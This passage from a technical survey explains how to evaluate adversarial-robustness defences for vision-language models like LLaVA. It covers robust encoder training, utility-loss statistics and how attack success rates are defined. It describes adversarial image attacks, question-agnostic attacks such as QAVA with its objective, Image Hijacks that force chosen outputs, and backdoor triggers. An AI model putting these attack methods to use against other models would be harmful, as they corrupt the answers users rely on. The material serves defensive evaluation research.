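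One problem that Schlarmann and colleagues identify with TeCoA is that its objective depends only on how an image compares with the ImageNet class names. An encoder could stop recording how many horses are in a picture and still match it to the right class. LLaVA captioned an unaltered photograph "Two horses standing in the snow" when it used the original encoder, but described one black horse when it used an encoder that TeCoA had trained at ε = 4/255. TeCoA training at ε = 2/255 raised CLIP's clean accuracy on ImageNet from 74.9% to 80.2%, but lowered its average accuracy on 13 other datasets from 73.1% to 60.0%.

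The other problem is that cosine similarity ignores a vector's length. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) point in the same direction, so they score the same under TeCoA's objective. LLaVA's projector receives the vectors at their full length, and it was trained on the lengths the original encoder produced. TeCoA can therefore change the lengths of the projector's input vectors without any penalty in training. Retraining the projector could fix this, but it would not restore details the encoder no longer records.

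FARE, Schlarmann and colleagues' own method, uses no labels or text. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, $\phi_0$, and minimises

$$\sum_i \max_{\lVert z-x_i\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} \big\lVert \phi(z)-\phi_0(x_i)\big\rVert_2^2 .$$

This loss pulls the features of every attacked copy towards the original encoder's features for the clean image. The clean image counts as one of the possible copies, so if the loss were zero, the new encoder would produce the same features as the original for clean training images. Keeping the feature vectors close also limits how much their cosine similarity to any text can change. Preserving cosine similarity does not necessarily keep the vectors close, because vectors of very different lengths can have the same cosine similarity to a text.

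In practice the loss does not reach zero. One reason to expect this is that some images differ only in faint detail. Suppose two photographs differ by no more than 2ε at any pixel. An attacker can turn both into the same image halfway between them, and the new encoder can give that image only one vector. If the original encoder gave the two photographs very different vectors, the new vector can't be close to both. The two squared errors must add up to at least half the squared distance between the original vectors. Training therefore tends to weaken distinctions that depend on faint differences. With a FARE encoder trained at 4/255, LLaVA also reported only one horse.

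FARE's loss also covers only the class token, the vector that CLIP's encoder produces to summarise the whole image. The encoder produces another vector for each patch, and LLaVA uses all the vectors from the encoder's second-last layer. Training with FARE could therefore let the patch vectors drift from their original values, though Schlarmann and colleagues report that including every vector in training took more memory and did not improve results.

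Some of the measured loss may come from the further training itself, whether or not the training images are attacked. *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2024) found that CLIP's clean accuracy on other datasets generally fell after further training on a small dataset, even when the training images were clean. The model forgets some of what it learned from its much larger original training set. The paper's method extends TeCoA and, according to *AGFT* (2026), uses the original model as a guide to reduce overfitting. With this method, CLIP's clean accuracy was comparable to the original model's and slightly higher than after ordinary training on clean images. To separate the loss caused by further training from the loss caused by training on attacked images, an evaluator can train a copy of the encoder on the same images without attacks and measure its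 accuracy too.

Training settings also matter. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) confirmed Schlarmann and colleagues' finding that TeCoA works better with ten attack steps per image and two passes through the data than with its original two steps and ten passes. A poor result may therefore come from the settings rather than the objective.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, argue that an encoder can become only so robust if its features are kept close to CLIP's. They trained LLaVA's projector and language model to work with an encoder that had been trained from scratch on attacked images with captions from the web. On TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in photographs, LLaVA's clean accuracy was 39.0% with this encoder, 42.9% with the original and 31.0% with a FARE encoder. These results fit Prach and Lampert's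 view that data is the main obstacle, although the encoders differ in more than the amount of data.

Malik and colleagues also tried adversarial training on LLaVA with its ordinary encoder. The model's average clean accuracy on four question-answering datasets fell from 54.5% to 36.5%, and its accuracy under their strongest attack was still zero. When they started from the robust encoder, the same kind of training lowered clean accuracy only from 51.9% to 49.4% and raised accuracy under that attack from 25.9% to 30.2%.

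### Preprocessed images, false alarms and reworded questions

Test-time defences don't change the model's weights, so they can't cause forgetting. Those that preprocess the image blur it, compress it or add noise to remove the attacker's changes, but this can also remove real detail. For example, a defence that rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 turns both 126 and 130 into 128. This erases an attacker's change from 130 to 126, but it would also erase a grey bird with a pixel value of 126 against a grey sky of 130. Accuracy should therefore fall more on questions about small writing or distant objects than on questions like "What sport is this?"

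Models can also use detail too faint for a person to notice. When Prach and Lampert kept only directions in the image data that account for a tiny share of the variation between images, ordinary classifiers could still learn to be accurate.

The accuracy loss depends on the strength of the preprocessing, and it can be small. Malik and colleagues added random noise to images before LLaVA processed them and found that this largely preserved performance on clean images. The noise moved the features of clean images much less than those of attacked ones. It also raised the average cosine similarity between attacked and clean features from 0.53 to 0.71. Their explanation is that clean images lie in a broad region of feature space where small movements don't change the answer, while attacked images lie in unstable places outside it.

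A detector tries to recognise attacked images and refuse them. It does not change the model's answers on the images it accepts, so all the accuracy loss comes from false alarms, the clean images it refuses by mistake. Suppose a model has 78.5% clean accuracy and a detector refuses 5% of clean images at random. If a refusal scores zero, accuracy falls to 74.6%, a loss of 3.9 points. The loss would be smaller if the detector mostly refused dark or blurred photographs that the model would have got wrong. A more sensitive detector catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms.

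Other defences reword the question, or ask it in several ways and take a vote, but a reworded question may have a different answer. If "What colour is the bus?" becomes "What does the bus look like?", the model may reply "large and red", which is true but unlikely to match any annotator's answer. Malik and colleagues tested prompts that warn the model about a possible attack. Such a warning might cause the model to add a caveat to its answer, which would also stop it from matching.

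Voting reduces errors only if the model answers the extra versions of a question accurately enough. Suppose a model answers yes/no questions correctly 80% of the time in their original wording and 60% of the time in each of two rewordings, and that its errors are independent. It answers both rewordings correctly 36% of the time, which is enough for a majority. It answers exactly one correctly 48% of the time, and its answer to the original wording then breaks the tie correctly in 80% of those cases. The vote is therefore right 74.4% of the time, compared with 80% for the original question alone, so voting lowers accuracy on clean images.

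## Measuring the accuracy a defence costs

Utility loss is the difference between the undefended and defended models' accuracies, so anything that changes only one of them also changes the result. A different sample of questions, a different prompt or a more lenient scoring script can easily change the result more than the defence does. Evaluators can avoid this by running both models on the same questions, with the same prompt and scoring script, and comparing their answers question by question.

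### The procedure

1. Choose the questions once. Draw them at random from the validation split, save their identification numbers and use the same list for both models.
2. Run the undefended model with the prompt its developers recommend. Have it pick the most probable token at every step, so that its answers don't vary by chance. Check that its accuracy is close to a published figure before going on.
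3. Switch on the defence and change nothing else.
4. Score both sets of answers with the same copy of the scoring script, and save every answer with its score.
5. Subtract the scores question by question. The average difference, times 100, is the utility loss in percentage points.

The check in step 2 catches mistakes that the later steps would hide. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, measured 42.8% accuracy for Llama 3.2 Vision, an open model for which Meta, its developer, reports 75.2%. They think the gap came mainly from the prompt format, image preprocessing and text-generation settings. Their figure is almost the same as the 43.0% that Goyal and colleagues' blind model scored on the validation split, so it is also worth checking whether the images reached the model properly.

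Fox and colleagues argue that the low baseline matters little because they were interested in how far accuracy fell under attack. But if a question already scores zero because of its format, its score can't fall further. If such failures occur at random, a change that lowers a working model's accuracy by 10 points would lower this model's by only about 5.7. A faulty set-up can therefore make a defence seem to reduce accuracy less than it does, even when both models run under identical conditions.

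Some defences make step 3 hard to follow exactly. Schlarmann and colleagues trained their robust encoders on 224 × 224 images, whereas LLaVA-1.5 normally takes 336 × 336. Running such an encoder at its training size therefore lowers the image resolution. The lower resolution and the robust training both reduce the accuracy users get, so the full accuracy loss is measured against the ordinary 336-pixel model. To find how much of that loss comes from the robust training, the evaluator also needs an undefended model that takes 224-pixel images. Malik and colleagues avoided the problem by retraining the robust encoders at 336 pixels, and they warn that their results may differ from the original papers' for this reason.

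Defences that add random noise or reword the question can give different answers on each run, so the evaluator should run them with several random seeds and report the spread as well as the average. The evaluator should also choose a defence's strength on one set of photographs and make the final measurement on another. If the evaluator tries ten noise levels on the same photographs and reports the one with the smallest loss, that loss is small partly by luck.

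### Five accuracies for one undefended model

Published VQAv2 accuracy figures for undefended LLaVA-1.5 vary considerably with the set-up. Liu and colleagues, who built the model, report 78.5% for the version with 7 billion parameters. Schlarmann and colleagues measured 74.5%, and Malik and colleagues 75.46%. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) lists 76.6%. *PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) reports 86.2%. It proposes a test-time defence of the same name, which rewords the question, splits it into simpler ones and combines the answers. Several of these studies also tested the version with 13 billion parameters, as did Fox and colleagues.

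| Source | 7B (%) | 13B (%) | How the source describes the measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 78.5 | 80.0 | developers' own figures, 336-pixel images |
| *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* | 76.6 | 77.6 | "exact match" |
| Malik and colleagues | 75.5 | | accuracy on 500 random images |
| Schlarmann and colleagues | 74.5 | 75.5 | VQA accuracy on all available samples |
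| Xu and colleagues | 86.2 | 88.6 | VQA accuracy |
| Fox and colleagues | | 87.4 | 500 validation questions, any match or partial match |

Part of the difference between 78.5% and 74.5% probably comes from using different questions. The developers' figures seem to come from the test-dev split, because *SVIT* (2023) gives the same 80.0% for the larger LLaVA-1.5 model on that split. Schlarmann and colleagues' figures are probably from the validation split, because their attack needs the right answers, which are public only for training and validation questions. The choice of split can change a score, since the program that always answers "yes" scores 1.9 points more on test-standard than on validation.

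Resolution may explain some of the rest, if Schlarmann and colleagues ran the undefended model at the 224 pixels they used for training. When Liu and colleagues raised LLaVA's input resolution from 224 to 336 pixels, its accuracy rose by 1.1 points on GQA, another question-answering benchmark. A 448-pixel version of the larger model scored 1.8 points higher on VQAv2 than the standard one.

The models may also differ. Malik and colleagues trained their own LLaVA models and updated the language model with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights while the original ones stay fixed. This may not matter much on VQAv2, since *SVIT* lists 80.0% for the 13-billion-parameter version both with LoRA and with full training. But the same two models differ by about five points on VizWiz, a set of questions from visually impaired people, where the LoRA version scored 58.9% and the fully trained one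 53.6%.

None of this explains the 86.2% figure. The best result in Liu and colleagues' comparison was 86.1%, from PaLI-X, a specialist model with 55 billion parameters. A model an eighth of that size is unlikely to do as well under the same scoring rule, so the 86.2% most likely comes from a more lenient one.

Fox and colleagues describe such a rule. They counted an answer as fully right if it matched any annotator's answer, contained one, or was contained in one. An answer that only one annotator gave scores 0.3 under the official rule and 1 under theirs. Partial matching also accepts many wrong answers. If the annotators said "man", then "woman" counts as right because it contains the letters "man". So does "1" when the annotators said "10", and "The bus is not red" when they said "red". Under this rule, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA scored 87.4%, compared with the 80.0% its developers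 reported.

Xu and colleagues call their measure VQA accuracy, but their figures suggest that they scored at least some answers as either right or wrong. Two of their tables, which compare variants of the defence and the language models it uses, contain 32 VQAv2 accuracies. All are multiples of 0.2 percentage points, as they would be if each of 500 answers scored either 0 or 1. Partial credit would produce values in between. For example, Malik and colleagues' 75.46% corresponds to 377.3 marks out of 500, which is possible only with partial credit. If Xu and colleagues scored their main results the same way as those in the two tables, that would largely explain the 86.2%.

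Comparing a defence's accuracy with another study's baseline gives misleading results. With a FARE encoder trained at ε = 4/255, Schlarmann and colleagues' LLaVA scored 68.3% on clean images. That is 6.2 points below their own baseline, but 10.2 below Liu and colleagues' and 17.9 below Xu and colleagues'. Mixing baselines can also make a defence look better than it is. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA scored 87.1% with PDA, which is 0.9 points above the baseline in the same study but 12.6 above Schlarmann and colleagues'.

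The difference in accuracy between two models varies much less from study to study than the accuracies themselves. The larger LLaVA scores higher than the smaller one by 1.5 points in Liu and colleagues' results, 1.0 in Schlarmann and colleagues', 1.0 in *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* and 2.4 in Xu and colleagues'. A study's set-up affects both models in roughly the same way, so subtracting one accuracy from the other removes most of its effect.

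Using the right baseline matters even within one paper. Xu and colleagues report that the undefended 7-billion-parameter LLaVA scored 44.5% under attack in their main comparison, but 47.2% in the table that compares variants of PDA. One of those variants scored 65.2%, a gain of 18.0 points over the baseline in the same table. Using the baseline from the main comparison would overstate the gain as 20.7 points.

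### How many questions are enough

An accuracy measured on a sample of questions differs by chance from the accuracy on all of them. If the true accuracy is $A$ and the sample has $n$ independent questions, each scored right or wrong, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}}.$$

With an accuracy of $A = 0.745$ on 500 questions, the 95% margin of error is 3.8 percentage points. With all 214,354 validation questions, it is 0.2 points. Partial credit makes the margin slightly smaller, because scores between 0 and 1 vary less than scores of exactly 0 or 1 with the same average.

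Malik and colleagues' 75.46% therefore has a range of about 71.7% to 79.2%, which includes the 74.5% and 78.5% from the other studies. Fox and colleagues estimate margins of 3 to 4 points for their samples of 500. When an interruption forced them to repeat one run with a newly drawn sample, the clean accuracy of Llama 3.2 Vision changed from 42.8% to 41.6%, although the model was the same.

The margin is larger for a difference between two separate samples, because both vary by chance. With 500 questions in each, it is about 5.5 points. An evaluator who tested the undefended model on one sample and the defended model on another could easily miss a real loss of 4 points, or find one that doesn't exist.

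Measuring clean accuracy takes little compute because it needs no attack, so evaluators have little reason to stop at 500 questions. Schlarmann and colleagues used all available samples for clean accuracy and 500 for accuracy under attack. An evaluator who does this should also report clean accuracy on the 500 attacked questions. Otherwise, the drop from clean accuracy to accuracy under attack includes the difference between the two sets of questions.

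### Comparing the answers question by question

Using the same questions for both models removes much of the chance variation in the measured accuracy loss. Some questions are hard for any model, and a sample with many of them lowers both accuracies. The loss depends on the number of questions on which the two models score differently.

Take an invented test with 500 questions, each scored right or wrong:

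| | Defended model right | Defended model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Undefended model right** | 337 | 35 |
| **Undefended model wrong** | 10 | 118 |

The undefended model answers 372 questions correctly (74.4%) and the defended model 347 (69.4%), so the loss is 5.0 points. The 337 questions that both get right and the 118 that both get wrong have no effect on it. If $b$ is the share of questions only the undefended model gets right (35/500) and $c$ the share only the defended model gets right (10/500), then the loss is $b - c$ and its margin of error is

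$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

The margin of error is 2.6 points, so the loss is between 2.4 and 7.6 points with 95% confidence. Someone who treated the two accuracies as coming from separate samples would get a margin of 5.6 points and could not rule out zero loss.

McNemar's test uses the same counts to check whether the defence changes accuracy. If it didn't, either model would be equally likely to be right on each of the 45 questions where they differ, like 45 coin tosses. A split as uneven as 35 to 10 would happen by chance about once in 4,000 tests, so the loss is almost certainly real.

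VQAv2 gives partial credit, so its scores don't fit into a table of right and wrong answers, but a paired bootstrap works with any scores. The evaluator computes the difference between the two models' scores on every question, then draws a new sample of the same size from these differences, with replacement. The average of the new sample is one estimate of the loss. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the estimates gives the confidence interval. Drawing the two models' scores separately would lose the benefit of comparing them on the same questions.

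VQAv2 asks between five and six questions about each photograph on average. If a defence blurs a dark photograph until it is unreadable, the model may answer all the questions about it incorrectly. Questions about the same photograph can therefore carry less information than the same number of questions about different photographs, so the bootstrap should draw whole photographs, each with all its questions in the sample.

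The effect of shared photographs on the confidence interval depends on how the evaluator chose the sample. Among 500 questions drawn at random from the validation split, only two or three pairs are likely to share a photograph, so the interval hardly changes. If the evaluator instead draws 500 photographs and asks every question about each, the sample has about 2,700 questions. With $m$ questions per photograph and a correlation of $\rho$ between the score differences for the same photograph, the margin of error grows by a factor of about $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$. In this sample, a correlation of 0.1 would widen it by about 20%.

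VQAv2 also asks most of its questions about two similar photographs, so if a defence rewords questions, one bad rewording can spoil both answers. The evaluator can repeat the bootstrap, resampling each question together with all its photographs, and report the wider of the two intervals.

Measuring a small loss takes a large sample, even with pairing. If the two models differ on 9% of questions, as in the invented test, measuring the loss to within half a point takes about 14,000 questions. With 500 questions, a measured loss of 1 point has a margin of error of about 2.6 points, so it is compatible with a true loss of 3.6 points. A finding of "no significant loss" on such a sample does not show that the defence preserves accuracy, and readers need the interval to see how large the loss could be.

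Xu and colleagues found that PDA raised clean accuracy by 0.9 points for the smaller LLaVA and lowered it by 0.7 points for the larger one. They describe clean accuracy as essentially unchanged, which may well be right, but chance would also produce changes of this size in opposite directions on a sample of a few hundred questions.

Reading the saved answers, both the 35 that the defence spoiled and the 10 that it repaired, also shows what kind of mistake the defence causes. If most of the spoiled answers are about small writing, the defence is probably removing detail. If they are correct but in the wrong form, the loss comes more from the scoring.

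### Longer answers and judged scores

Because the scoring program accepts only exact matches, wordier answers can cause a large drop in measured accuracy. If a defence made the model answer 8% of questions in full sentences, and the model would otherwise have scored 74.5% on them, overall accuracy would fall by 6.0 points. Liu and colleagues describe a similar problem with the original LLaVA, the predecessor of LLaVA-1.5, which did well in conversations about images but poorly on benchmarks that require short answers.

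A simple check is to compare the average number of words in the two models' answers. If the defended model's answers are longer, the evaluator should report a second score that ignores the form of the answer. Partial matching is the easiest way to do this, but it accepts some wrong answers, as the "man" and "woman" example shows. The usual alternative is to give a language model the question and the annotators' answers and have it judge whether the model's answer is right. The same judge, with the same instructions, must score both models without being told which one produced an answer.

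A judge makes mistakes, and they affect the measured loss in a predictable way. Suppose it accepts a share $a$ of the answers that people would call right and a share $b$ of those they would call wrong. A model whose accuracy according to people is $A$ then has a judged accuracy of

$$J = aA + b(1-A).$$

If $a$ and $b$ are the same for both models, the judged loss is $(a-b)$ times the real loss. With $a = 0.95$ and $b = 0.10$, a real loss of 6 points appears as 5.1. It is a bigger problem if the judge treats the two models differently, since long, careful answers can sound convincing even when they are wrong. If the judge accepts 15% of the defended model's wrong answers but 10% of the undefended model's, a fall from 74.5% to 68.5% appears as a loss of 3.5 points.

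The evaluator therefore needs to know how well the judge agrees with people on these answers. This requires people to mark a few hundred answers from each model, again without knowing which model wrote them. The evaluator then estimates $a$ and $b$ separately for each model. A single agreement rate would be misleading, because if 75% of the answers are right, a judge that accepts everything agrees with people 75% of the time. The corrected accuracy is $(J-b)/(a-b)$. With 200 wrong answers in the sample, an estimate of 10% for $b$ has a margin of about 4 points, which adds more than a point of uncertainty to the corrected accuracy. A judged score can therefore show that a large loss was mostly due to wording, but it is too imprecise to show whether a defence lowers accuracy by half a point.

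Some defences use a separate language model to write the final answer, which makes the comparison harder. In the full version of PDA, LLaVA answers three simpler questions for each of five rewordings. A text-only language model, GPT-4.1 mini by default, combines each set of three answers into one, and a vote picks one of the five results. Combining the answers might improve the score by shortening them, or harm it if the text-only model misreads them.

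The choice of language model can have a very large effect on accuracy. Xu and colleagues tried four language models with the same vision-language models on attacked images. The vision-language model Ovis2 was between 89.2% and 90.0% accurate with three of the language models, but only 61.2% accurate with the smallest, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Ovis2 scored 88.0% on attacked images without any defence, so the small language model must have spoiled many answers that would otherwise have been right. Judging answers is similar to combining them, so this is also a reason to test a judge before trusting it.

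The evaluator can separate the effect of the wording from that of the defence by adding a second baseline, in which the same language model is instructed only to shorten the undefended model's answers. If PDA's 0.9-point gain disappeared against this baseline, it would have come from the shorter wording.

### Images the defence refuses

The accuracy loss measured for a detector depends on how the evaluator scores false alarms. If the detector refuses a random 5% of clean images and the evaluator counts refusals as wrong answers, LLaVA's accuracy falls from 74.5% to 70.8%. If the evaluator scores only the images the detector accepts, accuracy stays at 74.5% and the detector appears to cause no loss.

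Dropping refused images from the accuracy calculation can even make a detector seem to improve the model. Suppose the detector mostly refuses dark or blurred photographs, and LLaVA would have answered only half of the questions about the refused images correctly. Accuracy on the accepted images rises to 75.8%, an apparent gain of 1.3 points, while accuracy on all images falls to 72.0%. A detector that accepted only the easiest tenth of photographs would score very well on accepted images, but it would be useless because it refused the other nine tenths.

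Utility loss should therefore be calculated from accuracy on all images, with refusals scored as zero. If the detector refuses a share $r$ of clean images and accuracy on the accepted ones is $A_{\text{acc}}$, accuracy on all images is $(1-r)A_{\text{acc}}$. Papers should also report $r$ and $A_{\text{acc}}$ separately, because refusals and wrong answers have different consequences. A person who gets a refusal knows that something went wrong and can take another photograph. Researchers who consider refusals half as bad as wrong answers can give them half a mark, but they have to say so. This scoring makes the result in the first example 73.3%. Empty answers, crashes and timeouts that occur only with the defence should also count as zero.

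The scoring script must mark refusals as wrong. The official rule gives "I cannot answer this question" a score of zero because it matches no annotator's answer. Fox and colleagues' partial matching counts it as right whenever an annotator answered "no", because "cannot" contains "no".

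## Counting how often the attack succeeds

Papers that report attack success rates differ on what the attacker has to achieve, whether the attacker knows the question, which questions count as attempts, and how many tries the attacker gets at each question. Depending on these choices, the same set of answers can give a success rate of 32%, 51% or 69%.

### What counts as a success

An untargeted attack succeeds when it turns a right answer into a wrong one. *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of attacks on models that process sound as well as images, states this as two conditions: the model answers the clean input correctly and the altered input incorrectly. Without the first condition, the model's ordinary mistakes would count as successful attacks.

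Some papers use the fall in accuracy as the untargeted success rate instead. *Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2025) does this for visual grounding, the task of locating a described object in an image. If accuracy falls from 63% to 31%, this rule gives a success rate of 32%, even though the attack spoiled about half of the right answers.

A targeted attack has to produce a particular output. *MissClick* (2026) tests attacks on models that follow instructions by clicking on a screen. The untargeted attack succeeds if the click lands anywhere outside the right element, and the targeted attack only if it lands inside another element the attacker chose. *DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark for models that make decisions about text and images, reports a "flip" rate and a "target" rate over the same denominator, so readers can see how many of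 the wrong decisions were the ones the attacker wanted.

Under the strictest rule for models that write text, an attack succeeds only if the output contains the exact target string, as in Schlarmann and colleagues' test with six target sentences. A whole sentence almost never appears by accident, but a short target such as "no" can appear inside another word, so for short targets the evaluator should compare the whole answer with the target after the usual text clean-up. The model may also give the target answer without any attack, since "yes" is right for about a quarter of the questions. The evaluator should leave out the questions where this happens. It also helps to add random noise of the same size as the attack to the images and count how often the target appears.

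Exact matching does not suit every attack goal. Fox and colleagues describe a 2023 study, *Image Hijacks*, in which one attack forced LLaVA to output an exact message and another made it answer as if a false statement were true, which it could do in many different wordings. Evaluators often use a second model to judge whether such outputs have the intended meaning. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined these judges in tests with harmful requests, where evaluators usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any one of several outputs. For some attacks, a single flagged output was weak evidence of success, and correcting for the judge's errors considerably lowered several of the reported success rates.

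The judge's false positives inflate the success rate more when the evaluator takes more outputs per question. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of outputs and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of ten outputs on about 40% of questions even if the attack never works. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged outputs instead of stopping at the first. On VQAv2, an evaluator can usually avoid using a judge by listing the acceptable wordings, such as "sofa" and "couch", before running the attack.

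A backdoor is a weakness that an attacker plants during training. The model behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. *VQAttack* (Yin, Ye and colleagues, 2024) mentions TrojVQA, which puts patches in the image and particular words in the question. The success rate of a backdoor is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the planted answer, excluding questions for which that answer is correct. The evaluator should also run a model without the backdoor on the same inputs, because a patch that covers part of a photograph can cause errors by itself. The evaluator measures a defence's utility loss by comparing accuracy on inputs without the trigger before and after applying the defence.

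### Whether the attacker knows the question

In most tests on VQAv2, the attacker alters an image to make the model answer one question wrongly, and the evaluator then asks that same question. This is realistic if an application always asks the same question. But someone who posts an altered photograph online does not know what other people will ask about it.

In *QAVA*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) took 32 VQAv2 photographs with 50 questions each and altered them to attack InstructBLIP, an open vision-language model, at ε = 8/255. They then asked the model all 50 questions about each altered photograph.

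| Questions used to make the attack | Accuracy on all 50 questions (%) |
|---|---|
| No attack | 78.00 |
| One of the 50 | 57.07 |
| All 50 | 42.41 |
| Ten unrelated questions, ordinary attack | 57.61 |
| Ten unrelated questions, QAVA | 44.85 |

An image altered for one question left many answers to other questions unchanged. The QAVA attack used ten questions drawn at random from the whole validation split, yet it did almost as much damage as an attacker who knew every question.

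The two attacks on unrelated questions differ in which part of the model they disrupt. InstructBLIP has a module called the Q-Former between its image encoder and its language model. The Q-Former takes the encoded image and the question, and produces 32 vectors for the language model to read. The ordinary attack works through the language model and tries to change the written answer. QAVA tries to move the Q-Former's vectors as far as possible from those it produces for the clean image. With $Q(x,t_k)$ for the vectors produced from image $x$ and random question $t_k$, it looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

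$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_{k=1}^{10} \operatorname{mean}\big(Q(x+\delta,t_k)-Q(x,t_k)\big)^2 .$$

This leaves out the language model, so it took about 5% of the time needed to attack all 50 questions in the ordinary way. Zhang and colleagues say they cannot yet explain why unrelated questions work so well.

The result was the same on VizWiz, which has one question per photograph. Accuracy fell from 33.1% to 10.5% when the attacker knew the question and to 10.7% when the attacker did not. The VQAv2 result rests on only 32 photographs, which are unusual because only about 50 in the validation split have so many questions. One successful alteration can also make dozens of answers wrong, so the 1,600 answers are much weaker evidence than answers about 1,600 different photographs would be.

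An earlier study, *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks* (Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues, 2023), reached a more reassuring conclusion. Cui and colleagues attacked only the image encoder and tried to stop it from recognising the main object in each photograph. With one of their attacks at ε = 8/255, the encoder's accuracy at naming the object fell from 89.2% to 31.0%, but the larger LLaVA-1.5 model's accuracy on VQAv2 fell only from 78.4% to 64.4%. Accuracy fell most on questions beginning with "What" and less on many beginning with "Is" or "Can", which were about other parts of the scene. Cui and colleagues concluded that these models are fairly robust when the question is about something other than the attacked object.

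That conclusion applies to narrowly aimed attacks. Both studies attacked the 13-billion-parameter InstructBLIP with the same budget and number of steps. Aiming at the main object lowered its accuracy by 19.7 points, and QAVA lowered it by 25.0. The comparison is rough because the questions differed, but it suggests that some of the apparent robustness came from the choice of attack. If a defence is meant for photographs that strangers will ask about, the evaluator should alter each photograph once, without using its questions, and then ask all of them. Attacks that work across questions are also useful for testing defences that reword the question, because an attack made for one exact wording may fail simply because the wording changed.

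### Which questions count as attempts

Many studies count only the questions that the model answered correctly before the attack, since an untargeted attacker gains nothing from altering the image for a question the model already gets wrong. The denominator then depends on the model. In *MissClick*, it was 1,071 tasks for one model and 1,123 for another. Other studies report robust accuracy over all questions. *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models* (Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) does this with 1,000 random VQAv2 questions.

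The two kinds of figure are linked. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) defines both for image classifiers and applies the attack only to images that the model first got right. With answers scored as right or wrong, clean accuracy $A$, robust accuracy $R$ and success rate $S$ then satisfy

$$R = A\,(1-S).$$

A defended model can therefore have a low attack success rate and still give few right answers under attack, if it gave few without the attack. In an invented example, two defences are tested on the same 1,000 questions, and the attack never turns a wrong answer into a right one.

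| | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on clean images | 630 | 700 |
| Right under attack | 310 | 330 |
| Right answers spoiled | 320 | 370 |
| Success rate among answers first right | 50.8% | 52.9% |
| Success rate among all questions | 32.0% | 37.0% |
| Share of all answers wrong under attack | 69.0% | 67.0% |

Defence B gives more right answers than A both on clean images and under attack, so its users are better off however often attacks happen. But B looks worse on both success rates because it loses more right answers under attack, both in number and as a share. It starts with 70 more than A and ends with only 20 more. B ranks first on the figure in the last row, which some evaluators might also call a success rate.

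A ranking by success rate would put the program that always answers "yes" above both A and B. The reversal between A and B also occurs in Bhagwatkar and colleagues' published results for two versions of CLIP's encoder.

One way to make success rates comparable across models is to use only questions that every model answered correctly before the attack, so that differences in clean accuracy don't affect the denominator. Yin and colleagues did this with five models and 6,000 questions from the VQAv2 validation split. Their attack, VQAttack, alters the image and replaces words in the question with synonyms, using one model to craft changes that fool another. It succeeded on 13% to 61% of the questions when the two models were different, and on 62% to 79% when the attacker had the pre-trained version of the target model.

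In the invented example, suppose that A and B both answered the same 600 questions correctly on clean images, and that under attack A still answered 300 of them correctly and B 310. The attack success rate on these shared questions is 50.0% for A and 48.3% for B, so B now does better. B's higher rate in the table came from the 100 questions that only B answered correctly on clean images, 80 of which it got wrong under attack.

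But this method hides what a defence does to clean accuracy. The 100 questions that A got wrong on clean images are left out of the comparison, and every model starts at 100%. The remaining questions are also easier than average, since all the models answered them correctly. The set changes whenever the evaluator adds another model. A success rate of 79% on such a set does not mean that robust accuracy on VQAv2 is 21%.

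Robust accuracy over all questions avoids these problems, but the evaluator has to decide how to score questions the model got wrong before the attack. If the attack runs on them too, it will sometimes produce a right answer by accident. If this happened on 20 of the 370 questions that A first got wrong, A's robust accuracy would rise from 31% to 33%, the same as B's. An attacker who wants wrong answers would leave those images alone, so those questions should still count as wrong. The most useful figures to publish are the numbers of answers that went from right to right, right to wrong, wrong to right and wrong to wrong, because readers can calculate any of these rates from them.

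The evaluator should also keep refused images in the denominator and report their number separately. *DecisionRobust* includes only samples with a valid response to the attack, which could give a misleading result for a detector. Suppose a detector refuses 800 of 1,000 attacked images and the model answers wrongly on 100 of the other 200. The success rate is 50% among accepted images but 10% among all 1,000. The 800 refusals are failures for an attacker who wanted a wrong answer, but successes for one who only wanted to stop the model from answering.

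The attacker may also get several tries at each question. *DecisionRobust* reports one rate that counts a question as lost if any altered version works, and another that counts every version separately. If an attacker makes five altered images for each of 100 questions, and exactly one of the five works on 40 of the questions, the first rate is 40% and the second is 8%. The first rate describes an attacker who can check which version works before using it, and is the one to use for robust accuracy. A defence that adds random noise will give some wrong answers by chance over enough tries, so the evaluator should also run the clean image the same number of times.

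### A smaller fall from a lower starting point

Fox and colleagues compared the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 with Llama 3.2 Vision, both undefended, and their results show how much clean accuracy matters. They ran an untargeted white-box attack on 500 VQAv2 questions at several budgets and measured robustness by the drop in accuracy. The shares in this table are each drop divided by the model's clean accuracy.

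| Budget | LLaVA accuracy (%) | Points lost | Share lost (%) | Llama accuracy (%) | Points lost | Share lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.4 | | | 42.8 | | |
| 2/255 | 80.4 | 7.0 | 8 | 36.2 | 6.6 | 15 |
| 8/255 | 79.0 | 8.4 | 10 | 33.0 | 9.8 | 23 |
| 16/255 | 76.8 | 10.6 | 12 | 36.2 | 6.6 | 15 |
| 128/255 | 67.4 | 20.0 | 23 | 37.4 | 5.4 | 13 |
| 255/255 | 51.4 | 36.0 | 41 | 31.4 | 10.2 | 25 |

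(Llama's clean accuracy was 41.6% in the run at 255/255, which used a new sample.)

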